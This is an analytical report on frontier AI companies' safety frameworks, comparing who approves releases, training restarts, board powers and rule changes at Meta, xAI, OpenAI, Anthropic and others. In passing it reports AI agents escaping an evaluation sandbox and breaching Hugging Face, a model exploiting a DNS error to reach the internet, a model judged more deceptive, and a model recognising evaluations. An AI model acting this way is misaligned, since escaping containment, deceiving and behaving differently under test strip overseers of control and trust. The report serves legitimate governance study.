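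Meta is also developing a procedure for staff to report violations of the framework, anonymously if they wish. All reports will go to the internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, so the Chief AI Officer would receive any report about their own conduct.

Meta is less clear about who approves trials on a small share of its users, which can still mean millions of people. If a model is likely to be more dangerous than earlier ones, Meta does a preliminary assessment before such a trial. Its definition of "deployment" includes these trials, which suggests that the Chief AI Officer must approve them. But Meta also says that not every requirement applies to every type of deployment.

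### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta's change log lists the naming of the two officers as an addition. The 2025 framework seems to have left the decision to a "leadership team" without listing its members, though that wording is unconfirmed. DevX's description of the 2025 version referred only to "senior-level decision-makers" who reviewed what researchers told them about a model's risks.

The new version also changes what the ratings mean. Meta's instruction for a high-risk model was "Do not release" and is now "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds because, according to DevX, Meta already planned under the old framework to release such a model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta has also replaced "Stop", the old instruction for a critical-risk model.

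Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the company's new framework more rigorous, which is partly true. A model used to get a high or critical rating mainly if it could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Now it can get one by being a material factor in a catastrophe, so more models should get a serious rating. But a serious rating now leaves more to the officers' judgement about safeguards.

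### The decision to release Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model in its Muse family, on 8 April 2026, one day after the date on the new framework. The decision to release it was more than a formality. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, testers couldn't rule out that the model, without safeguards, would materially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so Meta rated that risk high.

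Meta then added safeguards, including refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse. With these safeguards, the system scored 98% on BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. Meta gives a score of at least 80% as an example of an acceptable result.

On a test of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Muse Spark scored 47.7%, just under the 50% that Meta gives as an example of an acceptable limit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta concluded that Muse Spark's tendencies were within acceptable limits but needed monitoring.

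Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, also found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any other model it had observed. This makes good results harder to trust, since a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. Meta found signs that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of these concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision, but someone still had to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

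Meta doesn't name the person who approved the release in its summary of the findings, which concludes, "We therefore release Muse Spark". The report lists two teams as its authors, one for preparedness and alignment and one for AI security. It also has a section on the governance process behind the decision, but it is unconfirmed whether that section names the Chief AI Officer. Meta's framework requires such reports to describe the internal processes that "recommended" a model for deployment, which Meta could do without naming whoever approved it.

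Meta (2026) again wrote "we therefore release" and listed the same teams in its July report on Muse Spark 1.1. Readers can infer that the Chief AI Officer approved both models because Meta's rules require it, but they can't make a similar inference about Grok.

### What an xAI risk owner does

A risk owner is usually the person responsible for controlling a particular risk. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) planned to appoint one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. xAI's (2025) final *Risk Management Framework*, published that August, kept the risk owners but dropped the list of areas.

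In December, xAI (2025) issued a version written to comply with California's SB 53. It also required the risk owners to audit the company's compliance with the framework periodically and to watch for serious incidents. The June 2026 version still requires them to watch for incidents, but it refers to legal and compliance reviews instead of the audits. This may be an improvement, because the risk owners could have been auditing their own work.

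| Version | Risk owners' duties | Standard for release | Shutdown in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, February 2025 | Reduce the risks in an assigned area | Safeguards are adequate only if test results are within stated limits | xAI "would" shut the system down |
| August 2025 | Reduce identified risks | xAI will "balance various factors" | xAI "may" shut it down |
| December 2025 | Reduce risks, audit compliance, watch for incidents | The same, with reviews before deployment | xAI "may" shut it down |
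| June 2026 | Reduce risks, watch for incidents | The risks must be acceptable | xAI "may" shut it down |

No version of xAI's framework gives a risk owner the power to approve or block a release. xAI also doesn't specify who appoints the risk owners or how senior they must be, so a risk owner could be a top executive or an engineer with little influence over a launch.

Their role in an emergency is just as unclear. In the draft, xAI wrote that it "would" temporarily shut a system down if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. But it listed the shutdown among steps it would "potentially" take, so the commitment was already weak, and the later change from "would" to "may" weakened it further. The June 2026 version also lets xAI act on lesser dangers, because the shutdown no longer depends on a possible catastrophe, but it still doesn't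 oblige xAI to act.

Every version of xAI's framework leaves the decision on whether a shutdown is justified to an unspecified "we." Risk owners are responsible for noticing if, for example, criminals are using Grok to attack a power grid, but they have no stated authority to turn Grok off. The public framework doesn't identify anyone who does, though xAI may well have an internal procedure that does.

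### A final decision without a decision-maker

xAI's June 2026 framework sets a stricter standard for release than the two earlier versions. xAI now promises to release a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", whereas it previously promised to balance various factors. The framework refers to a "final decision" that reflects an overall judgement of the evidence, but doesn't say who makes that decision. Its governance section is two sentences long and doesn't mention a board.

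When a framework doesn't name a decision-maker, the decision falls to the company's ordinary management. At most companies, that would be the chief executive or someone they had put in charge. The decision-maker is harder to identify at xAI because it is now part of SpaceX. The framework comes from xAI LLC, but managers at either xAI or its parent could make the final decision. A SpaceXAI job notice, *Sr. Security Engineer*, describes a "flat organizational structure" in which people become leaders by showing initiative and doing excellent work. This description doesn't help outsiders work out who can stop a launch.

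It also makes the procedure difficult to check. Suppose xAI is about to release a new Grok model, and the risk owner for biological weapons thinks the model's filters are too weak. A product manager disagrees and releases the model. At Meta, an auditor could ask to see the Chief AI Officer's approval, and Meta would have broken its own rules if there wasn't one. An auditor at xAI could check that the company had evaluated the model before releasing it, as the framework requires, but couldn't tell whether the right person had accepted the results.

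The risk owner could likewise complain that the filters were too weak, but not that the product manager had exceeded their authority, because xAI doesn't specify whose decision it was.

Numerical limits can partly make up for this. The August 2025 version required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone who saw the results could tell whether the model met these limits, no matter who had approved it.

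These limits may not have been good. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment and that the framework as a whole barely reduces risk. But even a poorly chosen limit gives outsiders something to check. In June 2026, xAI referred to acceptance criteria, risk tiers and safety margins without giving any figures. The decision now depends more on judgement, and the public still doesn't know who makes that judgement.

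### xAI's reasons for flexibility

xAI argues that people can use its models in too many ways for it to anticipate them all, and that a framework has to change with circumstances. In the 2025 versions, it added that the benefits of a release may sometimes outweigh the risks that a particular test identifies. Its example is a model that is dangerously good at hacking. Giving this model to trusted security experts might prevent more attacks than it caused.

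The example is a convincing reason to let someone make exceptions, since a rule that banned any such release could make the world less safe. But a developer can allow exceptions and still say who makes them. If anything, exceptions make this more important to know, because the person making them is setting aside a test meant to protect the public.

xAI could argue more convincingly that everyone in a small team knows who is in charge, or that a framework shouldn't have to change with every reorganisation, but it makes neither argument. Google DeepMind could also make the second one. Meta mostly avoids the need to change its framework after a reorganisation by assigning the decision to a position, which Wang's successor would inherit.

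Before the June 2026 version came out, critics argued in a letter to SpaceX investors that xAI should have to publish a safety and governance plan if it kept developing frontier models, WIRED reported. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to WIRED. The June version says more about cyberattacks, one of the critics' concerns, but adds little on governance. SpaceXAI has advertised for an engineer to "own" its compliance work on AI governance, but nothing suggests that this engineer would decide on releases.

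### Who approved the Grok models?

xAI published its first model card together with the August 2025 framework. It is unconfirmed whether the model cards for Grok 4 and its successors say who approved their release.

xAI hasn't promised to publish this information. In both 2025 frameworks, it wrote that it "may" share the results of its main tests when it released a major new model. The June 2026 version requires xAI to document its risk assessments, but not to publish them or record who accepted the remaining risk. If a model card did name an approver, readers would learn who had made that decision, but they still wouldn't know whether the same person had to approve the next model.

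## Who decides whether training and internal use continue?

Anthropic comes closest to specifying who decides whether training and internal use continue. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide on the development plans that follow from a Risk Report. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee seems to decide, but only because that person makes "all final decisions". Google DeepMind requires approval for some internal use. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta mostly assign people to decide on releases, and xAI doesn't name anyone even for those.

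OpenAI stopped and restarted training several times in 2026. Its accounts explain why it did so, but not who allowed the work to resume.

### How this differs from a release decision

Staff have to finish their tests and reports before a release's launch date. But a training run can last for weeks, and the developer could stop it at almost any point, so there is no particular moment when anyone has to ask whether it should continue.

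If directors don't act on a training run that is already under way, the run continues and the model may become more dangerous. By contrast, when Larch AI, the hypothetical company from the first section, needed its board's approval for a release, inaction blocked the release. An approval requirement therefore only helps during training if the run has to stop and wait for approval.

Harm can occur before any customer sees the model. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the same month, describes failures that pre-deployment tests hadn't caught and that occurred during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, then restored some of it after adding new tests, better monitoring and more user control.

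Such problems can develop too quickly for a committee to respond. OpenAI later replayed the activity from the Hugging Face incident with its newer monitoring system. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. Staff on duty could have used those hours to stop the agents, but a board that meets every few weeks probably couldn't have.

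It makes sense to let many people stop a run but only a few restart it. The company can reverse a mistaken stop, though it wastes time and expensive computing power, whereas a mistaken restart could cause irreversible harm.

When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI doesn't explain who then decides whether the activity can resume.

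### What the seven texts require before release

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three policies and found that they set conditions for halting development as well as deployment. Deciding who judges whether a company has met those conditions is harder than setting them.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers major internal agents, as well as a "checkpoint" during development if OpenAI forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI writes that "we" will select the checkpoint, so it is unclear whether the team training the model or someone more independent will choose it.

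OpenAI requires stronger security during development for a model that reaches a High threshold. If that threshold is for cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has no clear role in ending such a halt. It must review reports and recommend next steps for "each deployment", and its options when assessing safeguards all concern a proposed deployment. It can still ask for more tests on a model that may be nearing a Critical threshold. But the chief executive could probably let training resume without a recommendation from the SAG and still follow every step that version 2 explicitly requires.

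OpenAI's compliance document is even narrower, applying to internal use only "in some cases", for risks that result from circumventing oversight. It probably wouldn't cover an employee who used an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve "relevant" development decisions as well as releases, but the policy doesn't require anyone to seek this approval at any particular point in training. Risk Reports cover internal models only if Anthropic has determined that they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research always meet this test. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, the next report has to discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable, but the model may have been doing research for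 months by then.

The people who approve internal use could also be a source of risk. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers use internal controls to restrict even the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if its competitors don't.

Google DeepMind's approval requirement for high-risk internal uses doesn't cover training, so a model could keep improving without that approval until someone wanted to use it in one of those ways.

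Microsoft and Amazon test models during training, but the approvals their frameworks describe come before deployment. Meta can rate a model critical during development, but it is unconfirmed whether that rating requires a pause now that Meta has replaced its old instruction to "Stop".

| Company | What the framework covers before release | What it requires | Who decides whether to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
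| OpenAI | Major internal agents, and selected checkpoints in training | Stronger security at High; a halt at Critical until safeguards are specified | Chief executive or designee, under a general clause |
| Anthropic | Internal models with significantly greater risks | A published risk analysis; delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Chief executive and RSO for plans based on a Risk Report; RSO for "relevant" development decisions |
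| Google DeepMind | High-risk internal use | Acceptable residual risk, with a safety case at critical levels | "Appropriate governance function", for internal use only |
| Microsoft | Screening at several points in training | Deeper assessment of models with frontier capabilities; any duty to pause is unconfirmed | Nobody identified for training |
| Amazon | Tests during training | Safeguards before deployment; any duty to pause is unconfirmed | Nobody identified for training |
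| Meta | Planned models and models in development | A risk rating; any duty to pause at critical is unconfirmed | Two officers assign the rating; nobody identified for a restart |
| xAI | Unconfirmed | Acceptable risk before release; any duty to pause is unconfirmed | Nobody identified |

### Did OpenAI halt Astra's development?

Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, so it is the best test of the halt rule. The main events took place within four weeks in 2026:

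- On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities and was pausing Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.
- On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
- On 28 August, it restarted that run.
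- On 1 September, it formally designated Astra as Critical.
- On 3 September, it began to roll Astra out.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But under the framework, OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level, and some Astra work continued. By 18 August, some training and evaluations met the new security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

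OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that the halt rule didn't apply yet, because OpenAI hadn't established that Astra was Critical. This defence is a little awkward, since OpenAI wrote in May that it sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. It also applied its strictest security requirements to Astra in August without waiting for a formal designation.

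The second defence relies on the word "specified". Under a literal reading of that word, the halt ends once OpenAI has described safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, even if it hasn't finished building them. On 7 August, OpenAI listed measures such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection against theft of the model. If that list was enough, the halt could have ended on the day OpenAI announced its finding.

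But version 2 also requires OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk from a Critical model during development. A written plan might end the halt, but it wouldn't satisfy this requirement if the safeguards didn't work.

Version 2 doesn't define the Critical standard. Its appendix gives security practices and sample safeguards only for High models, so OpenAI had to write the standard while waiting to resume training. Whoever approved the standard also helped determine how long the delay lasted.

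OpenAI followed the purpose of the halt rule reasonably well. It stopped work that fell below its new security requirements, and it held back its largest run for longer. Whether it followed the exact wording depends on when somebody decided that it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's accounts don't give that date.

### Who judged that Astra's training could continue?

OpenAI's two main accounts don't identify who decides whether training and internal use continue. In *Pacing model development*, the August post, OpenAI uses "we" for the decisions to pause work and to keep the largest run on hold. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI writes that "we restarted" the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Neither post mentions the SAG, the chief executive or the board.

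In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI writes that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Version 2 assigns this judgment to the SAG, so the group had probably given its view on the release by then. But the restart was a separate decision, made four days before that post, and the SAG may not have reviewed it.

The OpenAI executives' public statements don't make clear who decides either. Axios reported that chief scientist Jakob Pachocki briefed reporters on the changes. BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said training runs had to meet the new requirements and staff couldn't proceed with their work for "as long as it takes to get there".

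Someone had to check whether each project met the requirements before it could resume, although her description makes resumption sound automatic. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It prioritized safety and alignment work when moving workloads to the new environments.

Most likely, technical and security staff cleared the routine work and someone senior approved the largest run. Under version 2, the chief executive or a designee would have had the final say on that run, but whether either of them made that decision is unconfirmed.

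The restart took place before OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, but the large run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI had already tightened security on the assumption that Astra might be Critical. A more serious concern than the timing is that nobody outside the company can tell who compared the new safeguards with the risk, or whether anyone objected.

### The September pause

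On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. This gave the model limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

BusinessToday reported that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction, even if the project has no shutdown mechanism of its own.

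Who may give that instruction is unconfirmed. A responder might reasonably stop a single run, but stopping all the most capable models for 11 days would probably require a senior executive. Who ended the pause is also unconfirmed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, has a section on resuming frontier training, but whether it identifies anyone who approved the restart is unconfirmed.

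Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor. But the company hoped to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The head of safety systems explained the decision not to release the model, but OpenAI would need to decide separately whether to continue training from the same base.

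Anthropic also paused some of its training environments in summer 2026. It is unconfirmed who ordered the pause or allowed the work to resume. Under Anthropic's policy, the restart needed the RSO's approval if it counted as a "relevant" development decision.

### Who would approve a safety case for training?

OpenAI proposed a clearer process on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI believes it should require structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

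*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment. A safety case for training is harder to write because training changes the model, so evidence about its behaviour may be out of date within days.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 (Bu) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would approve such a case. The team behind the training run writes the case. Another staff member then looks for weaknesses and gives an independent view of the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond.

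The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run, even if the others approve it.

This is a much stronger check than the SAG's power to recommend, but it may not bind the chief executive, whom Bu doesn't list as a reviewer. Unless OpenAI changes its rule on final decisions, the chief executive could arguably overrule a veto. That would at least mean openly rejecting a senior colleague's judgement, with a written dissent on file.

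The senior leader in charge of a training run would be directly accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in performance reviews. That would give the leader a good reason to take safety seriously, but the leader may also want the run to go ahead, so the dissent report and the vetoes remain important.

If staff discovered a new problem, such as a security flaw, that might invalidate an approved safety case, OpenAI would immediately start a plan to pause all the affected runs. Training would also stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time.

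OpenAI presented these as initial guidelines. Bu reported that the company was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases, but it is unconfirmed whether the individual vetoes were already in force.

### Who decides whether Anthropic is in the lead?

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy describes two situations in which the company must delay development if its safety measures aren't good enough. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated research.

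In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it doesn't, it has to delay development and deployment until it does, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay its own work until it can.

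These commitments don't cover a close competitor with weak safeguards, which may be the most likely situation. In that situation, Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead and its competitors aren't all careful, so neither commitment requires a delay. This follows from Anthropic's argument against pausing while others continue, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in situations that Appendix A doesn't cover.

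Anthropic writes "we" throughout the appendix and doesn't specify who judges whether it has a lead. The chief executive and the RSO are the most likely judges, because they decide on development plans after each Risk Report. The RSO also makes judgement calls on how to apply the policy and could arguably decide this alone between reports.

Whoever judges the lead will often have to guess, because competitors keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know whether one of these situations applies. Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model would be especially hard to find, so the first commitment may rarely take effect.

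Ending the delay is also easier than triggering it. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, but it can resume once it no longer *believes* that its lead is significant. Suppose Anthropic has paused training and hears a credible rumour that a rival will finish a similar model next month. That could be enough to change the two officers' minds. They would also have a commercial reason to believe the rumour, because the delay would hurt the company most when a rival was about to catch up.

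If Anthropic resumed training because a rival had caught up, its argument would probably rely on marginal risk. Its next Risk Report would have to compare Anthropic with its competitors, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust might have to approve that report. But the report could come out months after training resumed.

A lead in released products isn't enough to trigger the commitment. In September, thezvi thought Anthropic had a clear edge among the most powerful models, and suggested that it hold back its next ones until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. This suggestion is close to the spirit of Appendix A, but the commitment depends on what competitors will soon develop, including models the public hasn't seen.

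In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. It later delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It is unconfirmed whether anyone at Anthropic had concluded that the company was in the lead, or whether the delay was related to Appendix A. If Appendix A required the delay, Anthropic can't resume until it has a strong argument for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead, whereas it can end a voluntary delay sooner.

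## What can boards do, and who can change the rules?

Of the seven companies' frameworks, only Anthropic's ever requires the board's approval. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, they hear about the decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it.

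OpenAI's board can reverse decisions but isn't required to review them. Microsoft and Meta refer to board oversight in general terms. Google DeepMind, Amazon and xAI state no role for directors in decisions about models.

Boards usually have other powers too. Most can dismiss the chief executive, for example, and a chief executive who knows the directors oppose a release will probably reconsider. But directors can use these powers only if they find out in time, which a framework can ensure. The table ranks the frameworks by how much formal power they give the board, from least to most. Quotation marks show exact wording, and "LTBT" is the Trust.

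| Company | Board's part | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | None stated | No mention of a board |
| Amazon | None stated | "Senior leadership" approves safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | None stated | "The appropriate governance function" approves |
| Anthropic, ordinary decisions | Information | The two officers "promptly share their decision(s)" |
| Meta | General oversight | The board oversees compliance with the framework |
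| Microsoft | General oversight | The framework is subject to board oversight |
| OpenAI | Reversal | "Where necessary, the Board may reverse a decision" |
| Anthropic, if marginal risk plays a major role | Required approval | "explicit approval of the Risk Report by the Board and LTBT" |

A board's ability to challenge a decision depends on its information as well as its formal power. Anthropic's directors receive the Risk Report and the staff's objections even after an ordinary decision, so they may be better placed to challenge one than Meta's directors, whose oversight role is undefined.

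### What OpenAI's board can reverse

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports from the chief executive. The full board may reverse a decision "where necessary" or order a different course of action.

Under this clause, the board could withdraw a model, restrict it to fewer customers or insist on more tests. As worded, the clause would even let the board release a model that the chief executive had held back.

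But OpenAI doesn't specify what would trigger a review, set a deadline for one or require one at all. It also doesn't promise to tell the committee about individual releases. A twice-yearly presentation on how OpenAI tests its models could count as "visibility into processes". The board presumably decides for itself when a reversal is necessary.

Suppose the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) finds a model's safeguards too weak, but the chief executive overrules it and releases the model the same afternoon. Nobody has to call the committee. A director who read about the release in the news could demand the SAG's reasoning, and the board could then withdraw the model, but by then customers might have been using it for days.

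OpenAI could largely fix this by sending the committee every case where the chief executive rejects the SAG's advice. The 2023 version of the framework went further by having the SAG's Chair send every case to the board.

Version 2 lets only the full board reverse decisions, but the committee may also be able to delay releases, according to Tweakers. If so, a few directors could stop a launch much faster because the whole board would not have to meet.

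On one reading of OpenAI's November 2026 post, however, even the committee's oversight is optional.

### The Foundation and the Irish company

Version 2 refers simply to OpenAI's board of directors. OpenAI's 2026 texts place the Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, so the Foundation's directors can presumably also reverse decisions.

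A nonprofit's directors can, in principle, put safety ahead of revenue. But they are further from daily operations than the company's managers, so they depend on what the managers tell them. That makes the lack of a duty to inform them more serious.

The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, who oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes", might have to consider risks that the Preparedness Framework leaves out, such as election interference. If they thought a new model's risk was unacceptable, they could cite OpenAI's commitment not to deploy a model until it has reduced such a risk. OpenAI doesn't say whether they could stop a release in the EU on their own, or what would happen if the Foundation's committee disagreed with them. If the Irish company is an ordinary subsidiary, its parent could probably replace them if they refused to give way.

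### When Anthropic's board and Trust have to agree

Some invented numbers show how an argument from marginal risk works. Suppose that without AI, the chance of a certain biological attack would be 1 in 1,000 each year. If a new Anthropic model were the only one on the market, it would raise the chance to 9 in 1,000. That is an absolute risk of 8 in 1,000, which Anthropic considers too high. But rival models have already raised the chance to 10 in 1,000. Because attackers could use those models anyway, adding Anthropic's would raise the chance only to 11 in 1,000, a marginal risk of 1 in 1,000.

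The argument can be correct, and refusing to release the model might do little good. But every developer can make the same argument. If ten companies each added a 1 in 1,000 risk on these grounds, together they would double the danger. Each company also has a commercial interest in believing its own argument, which is a good reason to want a second opinion from people who don't run the company.

The first of two separate tests in Anthropic's policy applies if Anthropic concludes that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead *partly* on the basis of marginal risk. In its Risk Report, Anthropic must then compare itself with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected the risk assessment. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

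Under the second test, the board and the Trust have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a *major* role in the decision. A Risk Report could therefore include the whole comparison with competitors and still need only the two officers' approval.

### Who judges that marginal risk plays a major role?

Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) need anyone else's permission. They are the most likely to decide this themselves, because they review the report first and the RSO makes judgement calls on how to apply the policy.

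Officers and the board might disagree in good faith about how much an argument in a Risk Report matters. A report could argue that Anthropic's safeguards are strong, the remaining danger is modest, and rival models are just as capable anyway. The officers might see the last point as a supporting argument, while a trustee might think the rest of the case would be inadequate without it.

The trustee could object, because the report must explain how the comparison with competitors affected the assessment. But if the officers have treated the decision as ordinary, the Trust receives the report only after they have approved it.

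Anthropic's rule for redactions is better, because the board or the Trust can decide on its own that a public report is significantly redacted. If the same rule applied to marginal risk, either body could insist on its right to approve a report, and the officers couldn't avoid the requirement by reading it narrowly.

### How strong is this approval?

Anthropic's approval requirement is still the strongest board provision in the seven frameworks. When it applies, the directors and the trustees must both approve the report, so either body can block it by withholding approval. The trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, by contrast, a decision stands unless the directors act.

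If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements under certain conditions, and its board doesn't have to agree. Google DeepMind's unnamed governance function can also take competitors' models into account. Only Anthropic treats an argument based on competitors' models as a reason to involve directors.

The requirement has a gap. The board and the Trust approve the Risk Report rather than each release, and the policy doesn't require them to approve the analyses that Anthropic publishes between reports. Anthropic could therefore release a model in April on the grounds that a rival's model is just as dangerous, and the board and the Trust might not have to approve that reasoning until the next Risk Report in August.

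It is also unclear what would happen if they then refused. The policy requires their approval when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision "to move forward", which suggests that Anthropic would have to stop. For a model that customers already use, stopping could mean withdrawing it, restricting it or just not releasing the next one. It is unconfirmed whether any Risk Report has needed this approval.

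### What else Anthropic's board and Trust can do

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust three further powers. The Trust can require the company to commission an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers, but only has to consult the board. The company must also brief the trustees regularly on matters such as model training, test results and safeguards, so they may learn of a problem before the officers make their decision.

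Together, these powers can make up for a lack of technical expertise. A trustee who doubts the section on biological weapons can ask for an opinion from a specialist the Trust has approved. If the report also needs the Trust's approval, the trustees could wait for that opinion before deciding, since Anthropic sets them no deadline.

An outside review after an ordinary decision can't stop anything, but it could embarrass the company if the reviewers disagree with the company's conclusions. The Trust can ask for a public or private review. A private review may be franker, but outsiders might never learn that the Trust had concerns.

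Anthropic's board also receives a quarterly update on reports that staff may have broken the policy, including unsubstantiated ones. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly. OpenAI promises in version 2 to investigate such reports, but doesn't commit there to passing them on to its directors.

Anthropic's board once had a more technical role, since the first version of the policy required it to approve evaluations in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024 because its most accurate tests were changing too often. The change seems sensible because directors are poorly placed to judge a test of virology skills, and their approval doesn't stop a test from becoming outdated.

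### Directors at the other five companies

Google's AGI Futures Council brings senior managers together with directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It makes recommendations on longer-term questions, but the Frontier Safety Framework doesn't assign it any decisions. It could still help some directors better understand the technology. Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function" could in theory be a committee of Alphabet's board, but Google's account of its launch reviews suggests that it is made up of managers.

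Microsoft doesn't specify what its directors see or when, so board oversight there could mean anything from a yearly presentation to a close examination of each dangerous model.

Meta is slightly more specific, because its board oversees *compliance* with the framework. That may be a narrow task, since the directors could find that the Chief AI Officer had followed every step and still think the released model was too dangerous. Meta's framework doesn't specify what they should do in that case.

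Amazon's process ends with senior leadership. xAI doesn't mention a board, and because it is now part of SpaceX, it would also have to specify which company's board it meant if it promised "board oversight."

### Who can change each framework?

A right of approval offers much less protection if the people it restrains can also abolish it, because a chief executive could then change an inconvenient rule instead of breaking it.

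| Framework | Who proposes or reviews changes | Who approves them | When the public finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and RSO propose | Board, after consulting the Trust | On or before the date the change takes effect |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | SAG reviews and recommends | Chief executive or designee | No deadline in the clause on updates |
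| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Several officers and groups may propose; the legal department oversees the process | Nobody identified | Within 30 days after a material update |
| Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to practices | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and xAI | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

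Anthropic's procedure for changing its framework is the most demanding of the confirmed procedures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change and the board approves it, so any of the three can probably block a change that weakens a rule.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't block changes to the company's safety policy, because the board only has to consult it. The directors could therefore remove the Trust's right to approve certain Risk Reports even if the trustees objected. The Trust elects some of the directors, and they might refuse, but the policy itself doesn't protect the Trust's powers.

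The procedure also makes it harder to strengthen the rules. Read literally, it means a board that wanted a stricter policy would have to wait for the two officers to propose one. In practice, the directors could probably pressure the officers into doing so.

OpenAI treats a change to the Preparedness Framework like any other decision under it, so the chief executive could weaken the definition of adequate safeguards shortly before a release, or reduce the SAG's role, unless the board stepped in. Unless OpenAI has changed this procedure, the chief executive also decides on the rewrite that Axios reported in August 2026, including how much power it gives the chief executive.

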